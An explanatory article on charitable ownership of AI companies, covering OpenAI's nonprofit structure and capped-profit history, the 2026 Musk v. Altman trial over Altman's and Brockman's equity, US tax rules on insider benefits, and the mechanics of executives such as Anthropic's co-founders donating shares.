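# Nonprofit Ownership of AI Companies and the Transfer of Executives' Shares to Charity

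## What it means for a charity to own a company

A charity can own a company as a person can, by holding its shares. The practice is more common in Europe than in the United States. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation controls pharmaceutical companies that sell blockbuster diabetes and weight-loss drugs, and it spends the money from its stake on science and global health. OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company that developed ChatGPT, began as a charity, and a charity called the OpenAI Foundation still controls it. The foundation's interest in the business was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Executives at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic own shares worth tens of billions of dollars, and some of that wealth may also go to charities,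 through gifts or, if a court ever orders it, forced transfers.

### Shares, cash and votes

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. If a company has 1,000 shares, someone who holds 100 of them owns a tenth of it. Cash rights entitle the holder to a portion of dividends (profits that the company pays out), the proceeds of a sale, and the growing value of the business. Voting rights let the holder vote to elect directors and approve major changes such as a merger. The directors hire and fire the chief executive, so whoever elects them has final control over how the company behaves.

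Usually a tenth of the shares brings a tenth of the dividends and a tenth of the votes, but a company can separate the two. It can create one class of share with ten votes each and another with none, or its founding documents can let a particular shareholder choose the board. Suppose the company with 1,000 shares issues 900 without votes to a charity and 100 with votes to its founder. The charity will receive 90% of every dividend, but the founder will choose the directors, who decide whether to pay one.

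OpenAI's charity, by contrast, has more control than its shareholding alone would give it. After OpenAI converted to ordinary shares in October 2025, the charity held 26% and Microsoft roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The charity alone appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time.

### The legal forms

A nonprofit is an organisation that may earn money but may not distribute profit to the people who control it. It can pay salaries and own shares in ordinary companies, but it must devote any profit to its purpose.

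US tax law divides charities into two classes. One class is public charities, which pass a test of broad public support or an equivalent test. The IRS, the US tax authority, puts churches, hospitals and schools in this class, along with organisations that raise money from many sources and organisations that support another public charity.

A private foundation is a charity that does not qualify as a public one. It usually gets its money from a single family or company and mostly makes grants to others. It faces limits on how much of a business it may own. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test* explains that it must also meet a minimum payout and follow stricter rules on dealings with insiders. The classification matters a great deal for a charity whose main asset is a huge block of shares in one company.

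A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also requires them to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue if the directors get the balance wrong, so the people affected cannot sue on that basis alone.

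A purpose trust serves a purpose and has no individual beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the trustees hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees fail in their duties. A purpose trust has no such people, so Delaware's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets the terms of the trust appoint someone to enforce it.

### Four ways to connect a charity to a company

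Different parties can hold a company's cash rights and voting rights, so "a charity owns the company" may describe quite different situations. The table sorts them by what the charity holds.

| What the charity holds | Where the money goes | Who chooses directors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash rights and control | To the charity and other shareholders, in proportion to their shares | The charity | The OpenAI Foundation since October 2025 |
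| Cash rights only | To the charity and other shareholders, in proportion to their shares | Other shareholders | OpenAI's 2024 plan for its nonprofit, which it later dropped |
| Control only | To other shareholders | The charity, or a trust in a similar position | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a purpose trust and not a charity |
| A promise of future gifts | To the present owners, until they give | The present owners and other shareholders | The pledge by Anthropic's co-founders |

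The plan in the second row would have turned OpenAI's business into a PBC, given the nonprofit shares in it, and ended the nonprofit's control. Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues opposed it in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The plan offered the nonprofit a very large endowment for health care, education and science. Hedley and colleagues replied that no sale price could make up for the loss of control. They asked readers to imagine a nuclear safety nonprofit that sold its control over the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good causes.

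How far that argument applies depends on the charity's purpose. A charity trying to cure a disease loses little by holding nonvoting shares in a car parts maker, because it can spend the dividends on research either way. The purpose of OpenAI's charity concerns the company's own product, so votes may matter more to it than dividends.

The appeal of holding control without cash rights is that the people who choose the directors don't get richer when profits rise. The Oregon State Bar (2025) makes this case for purpose trusts as business owners, arguing that people who don't gain directly from higher profits can make decisions with the company's long-term health in mind and consider employees and others. Facebook had already used a Delaware purpose trust to set up independent oversight, as Business Law Today (2019) reported. The drawback is that a trust without cash rights gets no money from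 the company's success to give away.

The pledge in the last row hardly counts as ownership. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the price of the November 2026 share offering. That implies a combined stake of about $140 billion. But the pledge is, in the words of Canelakes's (2026) headline, *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Until the founders sign their shares over, they keep the dividends and any votes, and can still change their minds. The value of the pledge also rises and falls with the share price.

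### How the question arose in AI

OpenAI's founders had both a charity and private rewards in mind from the start. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should develop it first. In an email that Hedley and colleagues quote, Altman suggested that the technology belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", while the people who worked on it would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

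In December 2015, OpenAI publicly introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that would build value "for everyone rather than shareholders" (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

OpenAI had badly underestimated how much money it would need. Its researchers found that the most impressive AI systems also used the most computing power, and by March 2019 it was planning to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Hedley and colleagues estimate that it raised only $130.5 million as a nonprofit, about an eighth of what its backers had committed. A nonprofit can't sell shares to raise money, as a company could, so it can only ask for gifts or borrow. Altman said in 2023 that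 they had "tried and failed enough to raise the money as a nonprofit".

In March 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the returns. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. Strictly speaking, the limited partners held partnership interests, not shares, though OpenAI (2019) used the phrase "startup-like equity". The new entity employed about 100 people, most of OpenAI's staff.

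#### The cap on profits

OpenAI called the new entity a "capped-profit" company. Each limited partner agreed in advance to a cap on returns, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment.

TechCrunch gave the example of someone who invested $10 million and whose returns would be capped at $1 billion. If this investor's interest generates $3 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $2 billion. If it generates $400 million, the investor keeps all of it and the nonprofit gets nothing from that interest, even though the return is forty times the original investment. In general, an investor who puts in *I* under a cap of *m* times the investment, and whose interest generates *R*, receives the smaller of *R* and *m* × *I*. The nonprofit receives any remainder.

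With a multiple of 100, nothing would be left over unless OpenAI succeeded on a scale that very few companies reach. Some people worried at the time that the change would leave OpenAI no different from any other AI start-up. They had a point for every outcome short of an enormous success. OpenAI answered that the enormous success was the outcome that mattered. If it built AGI, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

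The cap of 100 times applied only to the first round, whose investors included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. OpenAI expected later multiples to be lower and negotiated them with each investor. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which made its own deal with OpenAI in July 2019, was not part of the first round. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post correcting the misconception that the 100-times cap applied to everyone. Under a hypothetical cap of five times, the investor with $10 million would receive at most $50 million, and the nonprofit would start to collect far sooner.

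#### Who kept control

Besides the cap on cash returns, the partnership had terms on control that were strict on paper. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter, its statement of mission and principles, ahead of their own returns, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without such an interest could vote on decisions where the mission and the limited partners' interests might conflict, including any decision to make payouts to investors or employees.

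These rules show that OpenAI anticipated the difficulty. A nonprofit may not distribute profit to the people who control it. OpenAI's new subsidiary could pay returns to investors and staff, up to the cap. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were on that staff and also held three of the eight seats on the nonprofit's board in March 2019, with Brockman as chair.

In 2019 nobody could know what an interest in the partnership would be worth. Brockman disclosed in court in May 2026 that his was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested no money of his own, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). He testified that he received the stake in 2018, when OpenAI's commercial success was uncertain and ChatGPT was years away, the Daily Tribune (2026) reported. Asked whether the gain was consistent with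 OpenAI's stated purpose, he answered that compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission".

That defence has some merit. Charities may pay people for their work, and OpenAI was competing for researchers with companies that could offer them shares. But few charities have left one of their leaders with $30 billion. Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued over the change of course and wanted damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, but the court dismissed his claims as too late, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

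If Brockman had given his whole stake to the OpenAI Foundation that month, when OpenAI was worth $852 billion, the charity's financial stake in the company would have risen by about 3.5 percentage points. The charity would not have gained any power over the board, because it already appointed every director. A similar gift to a charity without that power might have brought it some votes or none, depending on the class of share. What changes when shares move from a person to a charity, and does the charity then govern the company any better?

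## The demand that OpenAI's leaders give their shares to its charity

In April 2026 Elon Musk asked a federal court in Oakland, California, to make Sam Altman and Greg Brockman surrender all their OpenAI equity to OpenAI's charity. He made the request three weeks before the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit he had filed in August 2024. Musk had helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and started a rival company, xAI, in 2023. He accused OpenAI's leaders of raising donations for a charity and then using its assets to make themselves and Microsoft rich.

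No court has ruled on Musk's accusations. On May 18 a jury concluded that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. By then the two sides had argued over who should receive the money, how much Altman and Brockman had gained, and whether a former donor could ask for it. Anyone who revived the demand would face the same arguments.

### From paying Musk to paying the charity

Musk's first demand would have taken money away from the charity. In January 2026 he told the court that he mainly wanted disgorgement, a court order that makes someone give up wrongful gains. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, put the gains of OpenAI and Microsoft at up to $134 billion. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) explained how Wazzan had calculated OpenAI's part:

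wrongful gain = *V* × *s* × *m*

Here *V* is the current value of the for-profit business, *s* is the nonprofit's share of it, and *m* is the portion of the nonprofit's value that Wazzan credited to Musk. Suppose the business is worth $500 billion and the nonprofit owns 26% of it, a stake worth $130 billion. Wazzan set *m* at 50% to 75%, so the wrongful gain would be between $65 billion and $97.5 billion.

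Wazzan's estimate gives Musk a strikingly large amount of credit for donating $38 million. Wazzan based it partly on Musk's share of the money OpenAI had received before Musk left in 2018. OpenAI asked the judge in the case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude the estimate. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), she found that Wazzan had explained it adequately. She wrote that she had to decide whether his method was reliable, not whether she agreed with him.

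Accounts differ on who would have received the money. The January notice did not name a recipient, according to Local News Matters' *Before the bell rings*, but OpenAI told the court that its nonprofit would have had to pay Musk personally. Wazzan's pretrial testimony supports OpenAI's account. When OpenAI's lawyers asked him whether the nonprofit would be paying back some of the gains, he answered that "some portion of their economic interests would transfer to Musk".

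At the end of March, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the $134 billion claim was equitable, as reported in Daily Journal's *Musk can't seek punitive damages in OpenAI fraud case, judge rules* (2026). In an equitable claim the judge, not the jury, decides what would put the wrong right. A week later, on April 7, Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, renounced any award for himself and listed five orders that he would seek instead:

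1. An injunction requiring the nonprofit and any for-profit subsidiary to honour OpenAI's founding commitments to safety, open research and broad benefit. The court would have kept authority over any product release, fundraising or corporate deal that touched on them.
2. The removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of both Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit.
3. The transfer to the charity of all equity and other personal financial benefits that the two men had obtained from OpenAI's for-profit operations. This included profits from self-dealing, in which an insider stands on both sides of a transaction.
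4. The transfer to the charity of everyone else's wrongful gains, including Microsoft's.
5. The reversal of the for-profit conversion and restructuring, so that OpenAI would operate as a nonprofit again.

Musk based the demand for the shares on the two men's position as fiduciaries of a public charity. Fiduciaries have a legal duty to put someone else's interests ahead of their own. He argued that the men therefore could not use their positions to enrich themselves, and that equity "should have been entirely off limits".

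Some of these orders would have conflicted. Brockman's shares are valuable because investors expect OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, to make a great deal of money. If the court had ordered the shares transferred and the conversion reversed, the charity would have received shares in a company that the court was taking apart. Musk called the reversal the most fundamental of his requests, so he apparently cared more about OpenAI's structure than about how much wealth the charity held.

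### OpenAI's reply and the judge's response

OpenAI replied on April 10 that Musk had surprised it with a new case just before trial. At a conference on March 13, Gonzalez Rogers had suggested to Musk's lawyer that Musk was not seeking any other kind of remedy, and the lawyer did not disagree. Both sides had prepared their evidence on that understanding. Musk could partly answer this complaint, because his January notice had said he might also ask for an injunction after the trial. But when OpenAI asked what he had in mind, he refused to say.

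OpenAI's complaint of unfairness was most convincing about the October 2025 recapitalisation, which Musk now wanted the court to undo. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed it and not objected, but Musk had persuaded the judge to exclude most of the evidence about them. His lawyer told the court that they had "nothing to do with the issues in the case". Musk's own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified that he was concerned about earlier restructurings, not the recapitalisation.

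On the shares, OpenAI objected that nobody had calculated what Altman or Brockman had gained. Wazzan had not analysed the gains of any OpenAI defendant except the nonprofit. When asked how much of the gain he had calculated for OpenAI belonged to the nonprofit, he answered, "All of it." His estimate therefore could not support the new demand against OpenAI, because a charity cannot surrender its own gains to itself.

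This objection is weaker than it looks, because a court can transfer shares without knowing what they are worth. It does need to know how many there are and which of them the owner obtained wrongfully. Musk argued that all of them were. If the court had instead found that Brockman deserved some equity for his work, but less than he held, it would have needed a way to separate the two portions, which Musk had not supplied.

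OpenAI also argued that Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. A lawsuit to recover money for an organisation belongs to that organisation, and lawyers call it derivative when someone else brings it on the organisation's behalf. Gonzalez Rogers had already dismissed Musk's derivative claims in May 2025. When Musk sought the money for himself, he had a personal claim but was asking a charity to pay him. Seeking it for the charity instead made his cause more attractive but his right to sue less clear.

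After a hearing on April 17, Gonzalez Rogers ordered further written arguments and put off deciding which remedies Musk could seek, Local News Matters reported. She did not rule on whether he had changed his demands too late. She also split the trial so that a jury would first consider whether the defendants were liable, and she would then hear evidence on remedies herself. She forbade the lawyers to mention remedies to the jury, so jurors would not learn from the trial that Musk had promised the money to the charity.

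According to MLex's *Musk ordered by US judge to file pledge* (2026), the judge had "significant reservations" about Musk's promise and ordered him to file a verified waiver of any award to himself, xAI or any fund that he controlled. Even a binding waiver would not have made Musk a neutral party, because xAI competes with OpenAI and could have benefited from the break-up of OpenAI's business.

On April 24, the last Friday before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reports that only two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint remained. One was breach of charitable trust, the claim that OpenAI had accepted gifts for a particular charitable purpose and then departed from it. The other was unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had kept benefits they had no right to.

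### Brockman's stake and Altman's lack of one

When Brockman disclosed his stake of nearly $30 billion on May 4, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had not donated most of it to OpenAI's charity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). A gift of $29 billion would have left Brockman with about $1 billion, the sum he had written about in 2017 in a journal that Molo had obtained: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

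Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Molo also pressed him on an entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

Brockman's journal made for uncomfortable testimony, but its legal importance is less clear, because people who work for charities are allowed to want to be rich. The entries would matter more if they helped to show that Brockman supported a for-profit because it would make him money, even though the charity had a better way to pursue its mission. The question about the $29 billion was a moral one, since someone who has lawfully earned a fortune has no legal duty to give it away. Molo therefore had to show that the shares were never properly Brockman's.

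Altman had almost no OpenAI shares to surrender. In an October 2026 interview with Vanity Fair, he confirmed that he held no direct equity and had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reports that Altman now considers this a mistake and wishes he had taken the stock. He said that having no equity was "weirdly, this big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think about the world that way.

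Altman did own stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy, which is developing fusion power, and the chip maker Cerebras. Both have made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI, according to trial evidence and Musk's lawyers in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Since Musk's demand extended to profits from self-dealing, these holdings may have been a bigger target than Altman's small stake in OpenAI. But a stake in a supplier is not in itself a wrongful gain. The court would have had to decide whether the deals were fair to OpenAI, what part Altman played in them and how much they raised the value of his holdings.

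### The verdict and the appeal

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and were unanimous. A plaintiff has three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. Musk sued on August 5, 2024, so he needed a breach that he neither knew nor should have known about before August 2021. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI answered that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had publicly set up the for-profit in 2019.

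Gonzalez Rogers had heard an hour of Wazzan's testimony on remedies when the clerk interrupted to say that the jury had finished. The jury's verdict was advisory, but she accepted it and dismissed the claims from the bench, so she never ruled on whether she could order Brockman to hand over his shares.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said it was substantive because Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Musk is right that the jurors did not clear Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves, because they answered only the verdict form's questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). Savitt may also be right about why Musk delayed, but the jury found only that he sued too late.

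The earlier rulings suggest that the underlying dispute was close. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that when Musk tried to block OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that it "remains a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that she nevertheless refused to throw out the claim in January 2026.

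At trial, OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had given his $38 million without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce" (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk relied on messages from 2015. In them, he told Altman that he wanted to discuss governance because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction, and weeks later Altman promised a "pure play" nonprofit. These messages show that Musk cared how OpenAI would use his money. It is harder to say whether they were specific enough to bind OpenAI permanently.

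Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. No appeals ruling had emerged by early December 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, suggested his appeal might be difficult because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and she said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this one. If Musk won on appeal, he would still have to prove that a trust existed, that the defendants had breached it and that he could ask for shares on the charity's behalf.

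### May a charity's leaders profit?

Musk's claim that a charity's leaders may not enrich themselves has some basis in tax law. Under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, an organisation qualifies as a charity only if "no part of the net earnings" goes to the benefit of a private shareholder or individual. Lawyers call a breach of this rule private inurement. The rule targets insiders such as founders, directors and officers, who can steer a charity's money to themselves.

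But the ban on inurement does not cover reasonable pay. A charitable hospital can pay its surgeons well, and an AI charity its researchers, because they give work in exchange. Pay becomes inurement when it exceeds a fair price for the work, because the excess is a share of the charity's earnings.

For decades the main penalty for inurement was the loss of the charity's tax exemption. This hurt the charity and left the insider with the money. In 1996 Congress added section 4958, which taxes the insider instead. It applies when a public charity provides an influential insider with more than it gets back:

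excess benefit = *B* − *C*

*B* is the value of what the insider receives, and *C* is the value of what the insider gives in return, including work. The charity may provide the benefit directly or through an entity it controls, so the rule could have applied to Brockman's equity even though it was in a subsidiary.

If a charity gives its president shares worth $10 million for work worth $8 million, the excess benefit is $2 million. The president owes the IRS 25% of that, or $500,000, and must also repay the $2 million to the charity with interest. A president who fails to repay in time owes a further 200% of the excess, or $4 million. Managers who knowingly approved the deal can also owe a tax.

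If the shares then rise a hundredfold, to $1 billion, the excess benefit is still $2 million. Under Treasury regulations, the IRS judges a fixed award by the facts that existed when the parties agreed to it, so a later rise in the share price does not make a reasonable award unreasonable. Later dates can matter, however, if the employee earns the shares in stages.

These rules help Brockman because the relevant value is what his stake was worth when he received it, which he says was in 2018. The regulations also allow comparisons with pay at ordinary companies, and co-founders of successful start-ups often own several percent of their companies. If directors with no personal interest in an award approve it in advance, rely on data about comparable pay and record their reasons, the IRS must prove that the award was unreasonable.

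Because Brockman was a leader of the charity whose subsidiary gave him his stake, it matters who approved the stake and what they thought it was worth. The jury made no finding on either point.

Section 4958 would have been of little use to Musk, because only the IRS can impose the tax and a donor cannot sue under it. He relied instead on the law of trusts and unjust enrichment, which measures recovery very differently. In her pretrial order, Gonzalez Rogers quoted a legal treatise under which a wrongdoer must give up the "net increase in the assets of the wrongdoer" attributable to the wrong. She also cited a 2014 California decision holding that defendants who had bought stock in a company whose founders had violated their duties could have to surrender their profit on the stock.

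Gonzalez Rogers was discussing Microsoft, but the same measure could apply to an executive. If Brockman's equity was reasonable pay, he owes the charity nothing, however much the equity's value has since grown. If he got it through a breach of trust, he might owe the charity most of the $30 billion, not just the amount by which the award exceeded fair pay in 2018.

Molo argued that OpenAI's leaders had breached their duty to the charity, comparing OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. On this view, the gains belonged to the charity because its staff, research and good name had built the business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the charity's stake in the business was now worth about $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. That is a good answer to the claim that its leaders emptied the charity, but a weaker one on Brockman's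 shares, because a fiduciary who profits from a breach may have to give up the profit even if the charity has done well.

OpenAI's value is also hard to attribute to the charity alone, because it grew from Microsoft's $13 billion and the work of many employees, including Brockman, as well as the charity's early research. A court might have allowed him some compensation for his work even after finding a breach.

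Musk's blanket rule against equity is too broad. Charities can lawfully reward people through a subsidiary, and OpenAI had announced in 2019 that some of its directors would hold financial interests in the new partnership. A narrower claim would have been easier to defend, such as that the charity's leaders had set their own rewards or that Brockman's award was too generous for what he was giving in return in 2018. Even then, the court might have transferred only some of the shares.

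### What $30 billion would do for the charity

In May 2026, Law360 put OpenAI's value at around $852 billion and the nonprofit's stake at roughly $200 billion. Brockman's stake of about $30 billion was therefore about 3.5% of the company. The table shows how these rounded figures would have changed if the court had ordered him to surrender all of it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the charity's stake | $200 billion | $230 billion |
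| Charity's share of the company | 23.5% | 27.0% |
| Brockman's share of the company | 3.5% | None |
| Directors whom the charity appoints | All | All |

The charity's stake would have grown by 15%. If the charity sold the extra shares at that price and spent 5% of the proceeds each year, it could give away another $1.5 billion annually. Until it sold them, the gain would exist only on paper and would shrink if the share price fell.

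The charity's stake would shrink if OpenAI gave Brockman new shares to persuade him to stay. If the company issued enough to restore his 3.5% and its total value didn't change, every other shareholder's portion would fall by 3.5%. The charity's stake would drop from $230 billion to about $222 billion, so the charity would in effect fund roughly a quarter of his new award.

The transfer would have changed the charity's control very little, since it already chooses the whole board. In a shareholder vote on something like a merger, 27% is still well short of a majority. Microsoft's holding, by contrast, was slightly larger than the charity's own in October 2025, and if a court had ordered Microsoft to surrender all of it to the charity, the charity would have owned about half of the company.

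Brockman would still have been OpenAI's president if he had lost his shares, with the same authority over its staff and products but without a fortune that depended on the share price. Musk needed the separate order for Brockman's removal to take away that authority as well. The charity's board could have Brockman removed without a lawsuit by telling the company's directors to dismiss him, or by replacing the directors if they refused.

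## How an executive's shares reach a charity

Greg Brockman could still give his OpenAI shares to the company's charity without a court order. He would need shares he is free to give, OpenAI's permission, a valuation, and an entry in the company's records naming the charity as the new owner. At a public company, he might also have to wait months for a ban on transfers to end. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away most of their shares, but promising does not complete any of these steps.

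### Which interests an executive can give

A vested share is the simplest to give because the employee has fully earned it and would keep it after leaving. An unvested share makes a poor gift because the company can take it back if the employee leaves before it vests. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share at a later date, so its holder has nothing to give until the company delivers the share, at which point the holder owes income tax on its value.

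An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. US tax law gives its most favourable treatment to incentive stock options, but their holders can't transfer them while alive. Some companies let employees give away other kinds of option, though the employee may owe income tax when the charity uses them to buy shares. Employees usually do better to buy the shares themselves, hold them for more than a year and then donate them. Someone who donates sooner can generally deduct only what the shares cost, plus any amount already taxed as pay.

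A profit interest entitles its holder to part of a partnership's future gains. A charity that accepts a partnership interest may owe tax on its portion of the partnership's business income, and the donor may lose part of the deduction. OpenAI's staff held profit interests until the October 2025 recapitalisation turned them into ordinary shares, which are easier to donate.

### The company's permission and the lock-up

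Private companies usually forbid shareholders to transfer shares without consent. Many also have a right of first refusal, which lets the company buy the shares on the terms an outside buyer has offered. A gift has no price for the company to match, so the shareholders' agreement may exempt gifts or require the company to waive its right. The charity normally must accept the same restrictions as the donor.

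OpenAI's employees could donate their shares only when the company consented. It ran donation rounds in 2021 and 2022, according to *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, and then made staff wait until November 2025 for another. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) reports that this round came about 18 months after OpenAI first told staff to expect one. The delay may not have cost charities money overall, because OpenAI's value rose steeply during the wait, but employees who wanted to fund something urgent with their shares in that time could not.

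Selling shares was easier. The Currency reported that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. OpenAI limited each person to $30 million, and about 75 people sold that much. Some of them put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants.

When a company goes public, insiders usually sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell their shares for a set period. Some lock-ups allow gifts if the recipient also agrees to wait. According to Pollard, many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

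Most Anthropic holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days from the prospectus of November 18, 2026, which would end on May 17, 2027. The co-founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, though Canelakes reports that some of their shares may be released after about 180 days. Either lock-up could end early, depending on when quarterly results come out.

Anthropic is releasing shares in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors, officers, employees and consultants other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Up to 303 million more were due for release on December 15. Lock-ups and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares in total, so few insiders could have given away much stock by early December.

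### Valuing the shares and changing the owner

A donor can usually work out the value of listed shares from the market price on the day of the gift. A donor who claims a deduction of more than $10,000 for unlisted shares needs an independent appraisal. Treasury regulations also require one for listed shares if a restriction, such as a lock-up, stops the owner from trading them freely.

The company, or a transfer agent that keeps its shareholder records, then replaces the donor's name with the charity's. Under Treasury regulations, a donor who hands a signed share certificate to the charity makes the gift on the day of delivery. If the donor sends the instruction through the company or a broker, the gift takes place when the company's books show the new owner.

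The timing of a gift of shares can determine who pays tax on the gain. In *Estate of Hoensheid v. Commissioner* (2023), a shareholder gave shares to a donor-advised fund two days before a buyer acquired the company. The US Tax Court ruled that the sale was by then so close to certain that the donor owed tax on the gain, as if he had sold the shares himself. The court also denied him a deduction of about $3 million because the person who valued the shares was not a qualified appraiser.

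### What happens to the votes

An ordinary voting share keeps its vote when an executive gives it to a charity, and the charity's board decides how to use that vote. Supervoting shares, which carry more votes each than ordinary shares, usually become ordinary shares when their holder gives them away. If a founder gives a charity 1 million shares with ten votes each, the charity receives 1 million votes and the other 9 million disappear, so every other shareholder has a slightly larger portion of the vote.

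Companies often make an exception if the founder will still control the votes. When Mark Zuckerberg set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015 as a company for his philanthropy, Facebook disclosed that he would control how the Initiative voted any Facebook shares it held.

However, a donor who keeps the voting rights may lose the tax deduction. In a 1981 ruling, the IRS denied a deduction to a shareholder who gave shares to a charity but kept the right to vote them, because he had given only part of his interest in the shares. A founder can avoid this problem if the company puts control in a separate share and the founder gives away ordinary shares.

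Anthropic's Class A shares carry one vote each, and a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The Class F share has no cash rights and belongs to a company that the seven co-founders formed. A co-founder remains a member of that company by keeping at least 2% of the Class A shares he or she held at the public offering (Sataua, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, 2026).

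Each co-founder holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If these are all Class A shares, the 2% that the rule requires a co-founder to keep is 4.8 million shares, which were worth about $400 million at the offering price of $83. A co-founder who gave away 80% would still have ten times that many shares.

The founders would therefore lose little voting power by keeping their promise. Together the founders held about 1.69 billion shares before the offering, and MarketWatch counted 7.73 billion Class A shares after it. If these founders' shares were all Class A and they sold none, they would have about 61% of the general shareholder vote, including the Class F votes. Giving away 80% of their shares would reduce that to about 52%. They would not control the board in either case, because the Long-Term Benefit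 Trust can choose a majority of the directors.

Charities that own Anthropic shares may not control how those shares are voted. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies among the contracts that Anthropic filed with its S-1. These authorise Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to vote charitable shareholders' shares, and the shareholders can't withdraw that authority. The charities can profit if the company does well, but they can't use those shares to vote against Amodei while the proxies last.

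### Choosing a recipient

The donor's choice of recipient affects who controls the shares and how much tax the donor saves. The table gives the federal deduction limits under section 170 of the Internal Revenue Code for listed shares held for more than a year. The percentages are of the donor's adjusted gross income, which is roughly income before personal deductions.

| Recipient | Who controls the shares | Most the donor can deduct each year |
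|---|---|---|
| The company's own controlling charity | The charity's board | 30%, if it is a public charity |
| Another public charity | The charity's board | 30% |
| A private foundation | Its board, which the donor may lead | 20% |
| A donor-advised fund | The charity that runs the fund | 30% |
| A 501(c)(4) organisation | Its board, which may include the donor | Nothing |
| A company that the donor owns | The donor | Nothing until it gives to a charity |

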